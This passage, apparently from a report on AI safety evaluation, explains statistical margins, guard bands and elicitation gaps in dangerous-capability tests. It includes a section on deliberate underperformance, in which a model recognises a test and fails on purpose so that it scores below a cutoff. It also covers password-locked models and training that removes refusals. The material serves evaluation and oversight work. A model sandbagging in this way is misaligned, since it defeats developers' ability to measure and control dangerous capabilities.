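In a plain comparison, the developer would clear a model with a true rate of 50% slightly less than half the time, because a score of exactly 50% counts as reaching the cutoff. The margin protects against false clearance even in a 100-task test, but it causes many false alarms at that size. The developer would clear a model with a true rate of 44% only 31% of the time, even though it is below the threshold. Using 400 tasks raises this to 78% without weakening the protection. Once the developer uses a margin, the main benefit of a bigger test is therefore fewer false alarms.

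Some guidance still compares the score directly with the threshold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organisation with a risk threshold of 0.25 and a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18, and concludes that the system is acceptable because 0.18 is lower. If that score were a failure rate from 50 trials, its upper confidence bound would be 0.27, above the threshold. With 100 trials, the bound would be 0.24, below it. The guide recommends confidence bounds elsewhere, but the example doesn't give the number of trials.

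### Repeated runs and similar tasks

Writing new tasks takes a lot of work, so testers may prefer to run the same 100 tasks again. A score varies partly because a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and partly because a different set of tasks might have suited the model better or worse. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation between runs but not the variation due to the choice of tasks.

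Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the tasks. Running each task twice cuts the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by a third. Four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. If the network tasks had the same spread, running each of the 100 tasks four times would lower the upper bound from 52.2% to about 49.8%. Running 400 different tasks once each would take the same number of runs and lower it to 48.1%. Unlimited repetition of the original tasks would reduce the variance only as much as running 300 different tasks once each.

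*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the American standards agency NIST, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its estimated performance across a broader population of similar questions (ExecutiveGov). With enough repetition, testers can measure benchmark accuracy almost perfectly, but repetition isn't enough to measure generalized accuracy. A capability threshold concerns generalized accuracy, because an attacker won't choose targets from the developer's test set.

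Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Suppose the 400 tasks consist of 80 networks with five variants of each. A model that breaks into one variant will probably break into the others. If the correlation between results on variants of the same network is 0.5, the variance of the score is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be for unrelated tasks. The 400 tasks then give about as much precision as 133 unrelated ones. The upper bound rises from 48.1% to 51.1%, so the developer can no longer clear the model.

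The problem can be even larger on real tests. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks with groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. Accounting for the groups made the standard errors 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large. At the highest ratio, 400 tasks would give only as much precision as about 43 independent ones.

Miller's correction adds up the covariances between results in the same group. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), this still gives the right variance when some groups contain nearly identical questions and others don't, whereas a model that assumes one common correlation is only approximate. But in simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals based on the usual formula were unreliable on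 small sets of grouped questions even after the correction.

### When the model solves nothing

The formula for the standard error fails when a model solves no tasks, because *p* is then zero and so is the standard error, however small the test. The developer would then clear the model after a single failed task, even though a model at the 50% cutoff fails half of all tasks.

Bowyer and colleagues treat this as a symptom of a wider problem with the formula, which relies on a test being large enough for its scores to follow a bell-shaped curve. They simulated thousands of small tests of models with known success rates. With 100 questions, intervals designed to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which works better on small tests. In the running example of 44 successes out of 100, both methods give an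 upper bound of 52.2%. The choice of method matters far more when a score is close to 0% or 100%.

If a model's true success rate is *p*, its chance of failing all of *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it fails them all, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. A model that fails all of 100 tasks could still have a true success rate of about 3%. The approximation is less accurate for very small tests. With ten failures out of ten, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

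Developers need this rule for threats where even rare success is dangerous. Gekker and colleagues, for example, set their threshold at damage in 10% of attempts. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need 29 independent attempts that all fail, or 44 for 99% confidence. If the threshold were a 0.2% chance of success, as in the earlier calculation about biological attacks, they would need about 1,500 failures in a row for 95% confidence. Repeated attempts on one network aren't independent, because the model may fail each time for a reason specific to that network.

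The same caution applies to the finding that Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. Five failures with no successes would put the upper bound on its success rate at 45%, and fifty would put it at about 6%.

### Deriving the margin from the costs of error

Researchers usually choose 95% confidence by convention, but a developer should choose *k* according to how bad each error would be. If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the earlier calculation gives a highest acceptable probability of false clearance of 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A model at the cutoff has a 1% chance of scoring at least 2.33 standard errors below it through random error alone, so *k* should be 2.33.

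Jiang and Yang (2026) derive the same relationship for factory inspections in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*. The table applies this relationship to a model that scored 44%.

| Cost of a false clearance relative to a false alarm | Tolerated chance of false clearance | *k* | Margin with 100 tasks | Margin with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 50% | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
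| 19 times | 5% | 1.64 | 8.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 99 times | 1% | 2.33 | 11.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 3.09 | 15.3 points | 7.7 points |

With 400 tasks and a cost ratio of 99, the required margin is 5.8 points, so the model narrowly passes with a gap of 6. A direct calculation confirms this, since a model with a true rate of 50% would solve 176 or fewer of 400 tasks about 0.9% of the time. At a ratio of 999, the required margin is 7.7 points and the model fails. If the score stayed at 44%, the developer would need about 650 tasks for the model to pass.

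Comparing the score with the cutoff without a margin is right only if the two errors are equally bad, which hardly anyone believes about a catastrophic capability. If a company counted only its own losses and used a ratio of 9 instead of 99, as in the earlier example, its required margin with 400 tasks would shrink from 5.8 points to 3.2.

These margins depend on the tasks being independent and numerous enough for the bell-shaped curve to be a good approximation. The calculation also weights every false clearance equally, although a model far above the threshold would probably do more harm than one just above it.

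Jiang and Yang make a less obvious assumption, that no earlier evidence favours one level of ability over another. They need it because the standard error describes how much scores vary for a given model, and doesn't by itself give the probability that this particular model is dangerous. On that assumption, a score of 44% on 400 tasks leaves a 0.8% chance that the true rate is 50% or more. But a surprisingly low score should make testers suspicious. Suppose the developer's staff had predicted a rate of 55% from the model's size and training, with a standard error of five points. Combining that prediction with the test result raises the probability to about 4%, well over the 1% limit.

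The 1% limit also covers every way of being wrong, but the margin of 5.8 points uses all of it for random error. If the developer divides the 1% equally among the four premises, only 0.25% remains for random error. *k* rises to 2.81, the margin rises to 7.0 points, and the model fails. The limit must also be divided when a release depends on several thresholds. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* makes this point about sensors, where a safety argument that relies on several test outcomes has to divide its error allowance by their number. If a developer must clear a model on cyberattacks, biology, manipulation and automated research, and will accept a 5% probability that random error makes any of the four results wrong, it can allow only 1.25% for each.

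### Guard bands and factory approval

Laboratories that test products against legal limits have long used this kind of margin. Suppose the law allows a toy to contain at most 50 milligrams of lead per kilogram, and the laboratory's measurements have a standard error of 2 milligrams. If *k* is 1.645, the laboratory passes only toys that measure below 46.7 milligrams. Measurement specialists call the 3.3-milligram gap between the two limits a guard band.

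The main international guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) by JCGM, a joint committee of standards bodies, also published as ISO/IEC (2012). It describes the choice of acceptance limits as a balance between the consumer's risk, that a bad item passes (a false clearance), and the producer's risk, that a good item fails (a false alarm). UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), which advises accredited British laboratories, includes rules that pass an item only if the probability of false acceptance is within a stated maximum. A laboratory that follows such a rule has to state that maximum, which no AI developer's framework does.

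In factories, the direction is reversed because a high score is the desirable one. The process capability index measures how comfortably a production process keeps its parts within specification, and companies commonly approve a process if its estimated index is at least 1.33. Jiang and Yang would approve it only if

estimate ≥ required value + *k* × standard error.

With a sample of 32 parts and a cost ratio of 19, the estimate would have to reach about 1.69. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, connect this rule to guard bands. They present little of the underlying mathematics as new, so AI developers would be adopting an established method. In their simulations, the simple formula worked reasonably well when measurements departed mildly from a bell-shaped curve, but noticeably less well when they were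 highly skewed.

The laboratory can check its instrument against a sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody has a reference model with a known level of danger. AI testers can therefore calculate how much their scores vary, but they can't directly measure whether the scores are too low on average.

### What more tasks cannot fix

Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty in the score but not in the cutoff. Suppose the 50% cutoff came from a panel of twelve judges whose average has a standard error of three points, as in the earlier example of the Angoff method. With 400 tasks, the combined standard error of the score and the cutoff is √(2.5² + 3²), or 3.9 points. At a cost ratio of 99, this raises the required margin from 5.8 points to 9.1. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, the margin would be 7.0 points, so a model that scored 44% would be too close to the cutoff however many tasks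 the test had.

Adding tasks also does not reduce a consistent error in the score, and it can make the consequences worse. Suppose the model would solve 52% of the tasks with the best elicitation, which puts it above the threshold, but solves only 44% with the testers' prompts and tools. With a margin of 1.645 standard errors, the developer mistakenly clears the model 31% of the time with 100 tasks, 78% with 400 and 99% with 1,000. The wide margin of a small test happens to give some protection against under-elicitation, but that protection disappears as the number of tasks grows and the margin shrinks.

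Unrepresentative tasks have the same effect. If every simulated network has a defence that real companies rarely use, testing the model on another thousand such networks will only measure the wrong ability more precisely. A bigger test also can't show what the model will be able to do after somebody builds better tools for it.

A developer should therefore stop adding tasks once random error is small compared with the other errors it has reason to expect. At a cost ratio of 99, going from 400 tasks to 1,600 would reduce the margin for random error from 5.8 points to 2.9. If better elicitation might raise the score by eight points, the testers would learn more by improving their prompts and tools than by writing the extra 1,200 tasks.

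## How much capability a test can miss

A model's test score is normally a lower bound on what it can do. Solving a task shows that the model can do it, unless it cheated or had seen the answer in training, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, better tools or more time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can't establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do.

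Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse. A developer worried about attackers needs to know what those attackers could get out of the model, which may be less than its full ability. If the testers are better at elicitation than any likely attacker, their score is a practical upper bound on what an attacker could get. Testers may have an advantage because, for example, they can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse and can train it further. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short of this standard. Testers also lose most of their advantage if the weights are published or stolen.

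Many sources call the shortfall in a score the elicitation gap. In published measurements it ranges from nothing to most of the scale.

### What cheap enhancements were worth in 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of improving a finished model by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Suppose a new technique raises a model's score from 40% to 48%. If reaching 48% without the technique would have taken five times the training compute, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 5. The table gives some of the paper's estimates.

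| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times as high |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times as high |
| Training it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
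| Generating 100 solutions and submitting the one a second model rates highest | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times as high |

Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. People who cannot afford to train a leading model could therefore still improve one considerably.

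Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers, often the ones that introduced the techniques, instead of running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products. For example, a model trained to reason step by step gains little from a prompt that asks it to.

### Prompts and tools

The best-known case of under-elicitation concerns CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. In one part, a model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of the memory reserved for its input. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta's researchers concluded that then-current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

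Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received a program's entire source file and had to reply with a single input that would exploit it, without writing down any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand built software called Naptime that let models reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and correct near misses over as many as 16 steps.

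| GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, as rerun by Project Zero | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo would have looked safe at 48 points below a cutoff of 0.50, but with better tools it would have been 21 points above the cutoff in one attempt. A wide margin gives little protection if the test stops the model from working normally, although in this case anyone who read the prompt could have seen the problem.

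The same tools helped much less with a weaker model and on a different test. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a single attempt rose only from 0.01 to 0.04, probably because it couldn't reliably chain the tools together. On a related test of memory errors, Glazunov and Brand made crashes easier to reproduce and removed an unintended easy solution. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.26 on a single attempt without Naptime and 0.32 with it. A developer that had measured the tools' benefit only on this test would have expected a gain of about 0.06 on the other test, where the actual gain was 0.69.

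The wording of a prompt alone can also change a score a great deal. The buffer-overflow prompt didn't mention that the model needed to find a flaw. When the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on 20 attempts with Naptime rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

### More attempts

A model that succeeds occasionally is more likely to succeed at least once if it can keep trying. This raises the danger only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A hacker knows immediately whether a break-in worked, but a novice with ten answers about a laboratory procedure may not know which one is right.

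*InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests how well models organise scattered information. Using the answer key to choose the best of three runs by GPT-5.6 Terra raised the model's score by 4.5 points. Combining the three runs without the key changed the score by −0.2 points with consensus and +0.5 points with majority vote.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a larger scale in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They work mainly at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic ten runs at each task and let them submit new answers repeatedly within a run. In half of the runs, the model got feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3-point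 gain is generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model would not have chosen that answer as its final one.

### More computing time per task

The same experiment measured the effect of larger token budgets. A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write before the test stops. The table shows average gains in percentage points across the six models.

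| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
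| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap because a model that submits more answers also uses more tokens, so a developer shouldn't add their values together. The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks.

Scores on hacking tests rise substantially with larger token budgets. Working with Irregular, AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. If the network test in the running example behaved the same way, and a task counted as solved when any attempt succeeded, testers who stopped at 10 million tokens would report 44% for a model that could solve 52%. The extra tokens are cheap for an attacker,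 since AISI's runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Larger token budgets also let models handle longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14. A small budget rules out the longest tasks first, and those may be the ones most like a real attack. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model finished AISI's simulated attack on a whole network, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

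Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, which often got stuck early. A developer that measured the benefit of a larger token budget on last year's model may therefore underestimate the benefit for this year's.

However, several 2026 measurements found little or no gain. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, but did not meaningfully improve them on a defensive test in which models investigate security incidents. On the defensive test, the extra budget often went to more searches after the model had already missed the important clue. Higher reasoning effort changed GPT-5.6 Terra's score on *InfoOrgBench* by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7). AISI suggests that more computing time helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.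 If so, small budgets are a bigger concern in cybersecurity tests than in tests that score written advice.

### Further training and the removal of refusals

After pretraining alone, a model continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. METR (2024) tested how much OpenAI's later training had improved GPT-4 on 195 agentic tasks, such as fixing a server. Using the same simple software, the model without this training solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which had it, solved 30%. METR then put considerable effort into better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance.

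METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But METR couldn't train GPT-4 with full access to the weights, and it left many obvious techniques untried. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may exaggerate the benefit of OpenAI's training.

Further training can also recover an ability that a model has but doesn't display. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested when this works in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

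On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains less information. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others. When the researchers had no good solutions but could recognise good answers, they often recovered most of the ability by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts.

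Training on a weak model's solutions did not fully recover the hidden ability, however many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning worked only if the model's attempts were already good enough to build on. Training is therefore least reliable for recovering abilities beyond those of the people who would write the examples, which could include designing a new pathogen. The locked models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. They had been locked by ordinary training, so an ability hidden in some other way might be harder to recover.

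Refusals lower a score even more directly. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which a small amount of further training undid a model's safety training. GPT-Rosalind-6 shares Astra's weights but refuses less, so comparing the two shows roughly how much refusals lower a score. It scored 15 points higher than Astra on the 60-question test of tacit knowledge. When refusals counted as correct, Astra scored three questions higher. That scoring rule may therefore slightly overstate a model's capability, which is safer than understating it.

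### Scores from outside and inside the company

Developers usually know better than outsiders how to run their own models. In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol was already in use, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that its staff had been confused by the model's low scores on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The score tripled after they switched on two settings, one that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and one that condensed long histories.

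ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, found a large difference for the next flagship model too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep notes of its choice, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. The higher score cost $19,000 to obtain, and the lower one cost $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the second kind of software even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

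The standard score is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same software. A release decision should use the higher score if customers or attackers can use the settings that produced it. These are puzzle games, so the 37-point difference isn't an estimate of how much a hacking test would miss. But it shows that a score can be far too low even when competent testers run a leading model on a well-known test.

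A developer's own agent software doesn't always improve its model's results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose software with the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It found no significant difference in time horizon for either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Raising the token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result. METR also examined tasks where the companies' agents did unusually badly, and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Reading failed attempts in this way takes little effort and can reveal under-elicitation.

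Outside evaluators can't always tell how much capability their tests miss. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation. If OpenAI had overlooked a way to elicit more capability, METR would probably have missed it too.

### Deliberate underperformance

All of these shortfalls could occur even when a model is trying to do well. A model might also recognise that it is being tested for a dangerous ability and fail on purpose, or behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the network tasks but deliberately fails a quarter of those it could solve. It would score 45%, below the 50% cutoff.

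An ordinary error bar doesn't account for a model holding back, because a model that did so consistently would score close to 45% every time. Past gains don't help either, since nobody has a record of the cases where underperformance went unnoticed. Further training may recover the ability where people can supply good examples, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that no such examples exist for, say, kinds of software flaw that humans haven't discovered. A developer needs separate evidence that its model isn't holding back, rather than a few extra points of margin.

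### Estimating an allowance from past gains

A developer can correct for ordinary under-elicitation by adding an allowance, in points, to the measured score before comparing it with the cutoff. The most direct evidence for the size of the allowance comes from earlier models' results on the same test. For example, a developer might have kept the following records, which are invented for illustration.

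| Earlier model | Score at release | Best score anyone later obtained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| B | 26% | 31% | 5 points |
| C | 31% | 34% | 3 points |
| D | 35% | 47% | 12 points |
| E | 39% | 45% | 6 points |

The average gain is 6 points, which would put the new model's 44% score exactly at the cutoff. Gains will often exceed the average, so using the largest gain, 12 points, is safer. But if the new model's gain is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, it still has a one-in-six chance of being the largest yet. Reducing that chance to 5% would take records of 19 earlier models, and 1% would take 99. No developer has tested that many comparable models on one test, so past gains alone can't support the 1% limit from the earlier example.

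A gain in percentage points at one score also doesn't transfer well to another. A model that scores 90%, for example, can't gain 12 points. One way to adjust is to assume that better elicitation multiplies the odds of solving a task by the same factor at any starting score. A rise from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds by 1.71. That factor would raise a score of 44% to 57%, but a score of 90% only to 94%.

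A developer with no history on its own test could make a first estimate from published compute-equivalent gains. If tenfold more training compute typically adds 12 points on the test, then a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of *g* adds 12 × log₁₀ *g* points. A gain of 5 adds 8.4 points and a gain of 20 adds 15.6, both more than the six-point gap. This is only a rough check, because the published figures come from older models and different tasks.

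### Estimating it from the curve of score against effort

The developer can also look at whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the largest budget tested as

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if the slope is below 1. By that measure, all ten models they examined on hacking-competition tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

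Suppose the new model solved 41% of 400 network tasks within 5 million tokens and 44% within 10 million. The slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If an attacker might use 100 million tokens per task and the trend continues, the allowance is 10 points and the predicted score is 54%. The model would reach the 50% cutoff at 40 million tokens. Assuming a constant slope is reasonable for hacking tasks because AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points.

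Testers should take both scores from the same runs, as *Beyond Success Rate* recommends, by checking which tasks the model had already solved at 5 million tokens. This greatly reduces random error. Here the 3-point difference comes from 12 tasks and has a standard error of about 0.9 points. With two separate sets of runs, the standard error could be as high as 3.5 points, which is larger than the difference. Extending the slope over a tenfold increase also multiplies its error, so the 10-point allowance has a 95% upper bound of 14.6 points.

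The allowance is added to the margin for random error, because under-elicitation only lowers a score, while chance can raise or lower it. With an allowance of 10 points and the margin for a cost ratio of 99, the model would have to score about 34% or lower to count as below the threshold.

The straight line may be wrong in either direction. Scores may level off soon after the test stops, which would make the allowance too large. A curve that has already levelled off can be more misleading, because a limit on the number of steps or poor handling of long histories may have flattened it. If the software shows a model how many tokens remain, the model may hurry to submit answers near the end, which makes the curve steeper there.

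### Checking the testers on a locked model

Password-locked models can show how much ability testers miss. A colleague could lock a model that scores 60% with the password, then ask the testers to get the highest score they can without it. If they reach 53%, they missed 7 points of known ability. This is the closest AI testers can come to checking a laboratory with a sample that contains a known amount of lead. However, the test measures only how much of the deliberately hidden ability they recover, so it would not show whether the same model could score 75% with tools nobody on the team has thought of.

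Every method of setting an allowance can miss gains from new techniques. Records of past gains include only techniques people have already tried, and a curve of score against effort shows only the effect of more effort of the same kind. Before Naptime, a tester could have plotted GPT-4 Turbo's scores of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.20 as the number of attempts grew. Glazunov and Brand expected that curve to level off around 0.50, because all the successes were partial. It would not have led the tester to expect a score of 0.71 on a single attempt with a debugger.

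## How the cutoff and elicitation coverage depend on each other

Because an unexpected technique can improve a model so much, a developer also has to consider how many techniques it hasn't tried. Elicitation coverage is the share of threat-relevant tasks and elicitation methods included in the evaluation. A developer with poor coverage may still be able to clear a model that scores very low, but it must have tried almost all the relevant tasks and methods to clear one that scores just below the cutoff.

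### What coverage consists of

Coverage depends on the tasks the threat involves, the methods available for eliciting the model's ability, and the effort testers put into each method. The table shows how many days the testers in the network example might have spent on each combination of task and method.

| Method | Finding a way in | Moving between computers | Doing damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | 5 | 5 | 2 |
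| Debugger and other hacking tools | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Larger token budget | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Further training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The testers worked on six of the twelve combinations, but calling this 50% coverage would be misleading. Further training might add more than all the other methods together. Three days may be enough to connect the model to a debugger, but not to find out how it uses one best. The table also leaves out any method the testers haven't thought of.

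Outsiders can still learn more from such a table than from the score alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR's finding that on some agentic tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

The model has reached the cutoff if any one method gets it to solve 50% of the tasks without cheating. To show that the model is below the cutoff, the developer has to argue that no relevant method would get it to 50%, including methods nobody tried.

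In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much each kind of result should change the odds that a model is dangerous. If a testing procedure wrongly reports a capability 1% of the time, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has it by about 100. A failure barely changes the odds if the procedure would rarely have succeeded even on a model with the capability.

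Failures are more informative when we want to estimate how often a model causes harm in ordinary use. Seeing 520 harmless replies in a row multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14. But if the two possible rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

In general, *n* independent failures multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by

((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))ⁿ,

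where *q*₁ is the chance that the procedure succeeds on a dangerous model and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds on a harmless one. In one of Kaur's examples, these chances are 90% and 10%, and a single failure makes the odds nine times lower. If the procedure also succeeded on 85% of harmless models, a failure would make the odds only 1.5 times lower. A testing team that boasts of how often its attacks work should therefore also report how often they work on models known to be harmless.

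### Thin testing with a low cutoff, or thorough testing with a high one

A developer can make its test more likely to flag a dangerous model by improving elicitation coverage or by lowering the cutoff. Better coverage raises the scores of models whose abilities the testers had been missing. A lower cutoff flags more models at their existing scores, including many harmless ones. In this invented example, the developer believes before the test that its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous.

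| Coverage and cutoff | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, 50% | 30% | 2% | 15% |
| Thin, 25% | 90% | 40% | 4% |
| Thorough, 50% | 90% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Thorough, 25% | 99% | 60% | 0.6% |

Limited testing with a cutoff of 50% causes few false alarms, but clearance is weak evidence that a model is safe. Lowering the cutoff to 25% makes clearance more reliable without further testing, but restricts 40% of harmless models. Thorough testing with the 50% cutoff makes clearance slightly more reliable than that and restricts only 5% of harmless models. Keeping the cutoff at 50% and requiring a margin of 25 points would have the same effect on releases as lowering the cutoff to 25%.

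Goemans and colleagues say that conservative thresholds "can serve as a mitigation measure" for imperfect elicitation. This works only if the developer lowers the threshold by more than the gain in score that elicitation missed. A developer relying on GPT-4 Turbo's original single-attempt score on the buffer-overflow test would have needed a cutoff of 0.02 or lower to flag the model.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* pairs simple benchmarks with cutoffs set "conservatively to err on the side of safety". This suits a small developer whose models score far below the cutoffs. If a leading developer used the same cutoffs, every model it released would exceed them, and it would learn nothing from the test.

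The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies decide how deeply to test a model partly by how close it may be to a threshold. If the model is far from the threshold, even a large measurement error wouldn't put it close. But a developer that uses a limited test to judge this distance may be relying on a score that better coverage would change.

### A calculation with untried methods

The required gap depends on the number of untried methods. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the gain from each method follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 points, so small gains are more common than large ones. The chance that one method adds more than *g* points is then e^(−*g*/5), which is 30% for a gap of 6 points.

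If there are *m* untried methods with independent gains, and an attacker can use whichever one works best, the chance that at least one closes the gap is

1 − (1 − e^(−*g*/5))ᵐ.

The table uses the cutoff of 50%.

| Untried methods | Chance that at least one closes a 6-point gap | Gap that keeps the chance at 5% | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15.0 points | 35.0% |
| 2 | 51% | 18.4 points | 31.6% |
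| 5 | 83% | 22.9 points | 27.1% |
| 10 | 97% | 26.4 points | 23.6% |

The model that scored 44% fails even with one untried method. A developer with ten untried methods needs a gap 8 points wider than a developer with two. The calculation leaves out random error, so these are minimum gaps.

Trying an elicitation method leaves one fewer untried, but may also raise the model's score. Suppose a model scores 30%, which is 20 points below the cutoff, and ten methods remain untried. The gap is too narrow, because there is a 17% chance that at least one of these methods would close it. The testers then try eight of them. There is a 14% chance that at least one reaches the cutoff, in which case the developer knows that the model needs safeguards. Otherwise, there is a 3.6% chance that at least one of the two remaining methods would close the original gap, and the developer can clear the model.

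The extra testing gives an 86% chance of clearing a model that the developer would otherwise have had to restrict. Trying all eight methods at $300,000 each costs $2.4 million, which is worthwhile if the safeguards would cost $10 million. If the safeguards would cost only $1 million, the developer should apply them and skip the tests.

The answer changes if methods can build on one another. The best of the eight would add 13.6 points on average, raising the score from 30% to about 44%. If either remaining method could add its gain to that new score, the gap to the 50% cutoff would be only about 6 points, and the chance of closing it would be 51%. If an attacker could combine the gains from all untried methods, the score would have to be 23.7 points below the cutoff with two methods untried, and 78.5 points below with ten. No model could meet the second requirement, since even a score of zero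 is only 50 points below the cutoff.

The gains from different methods may also be related. If ten prompts all exploit the same weakness in the original test, they amount to one method and require a gap of 15 points instead of 26.4. But uncertainty about how well the model responds to elicitation widens the gap. Suppose testers think the average gain is equally likely to be 2 points or 8. The overall average is still 5, but the required gap for ten methods rises to 36.5 points, because every method is likely to add a lot if the average is 8. Trying a few methods would help the testers find out which average is right.

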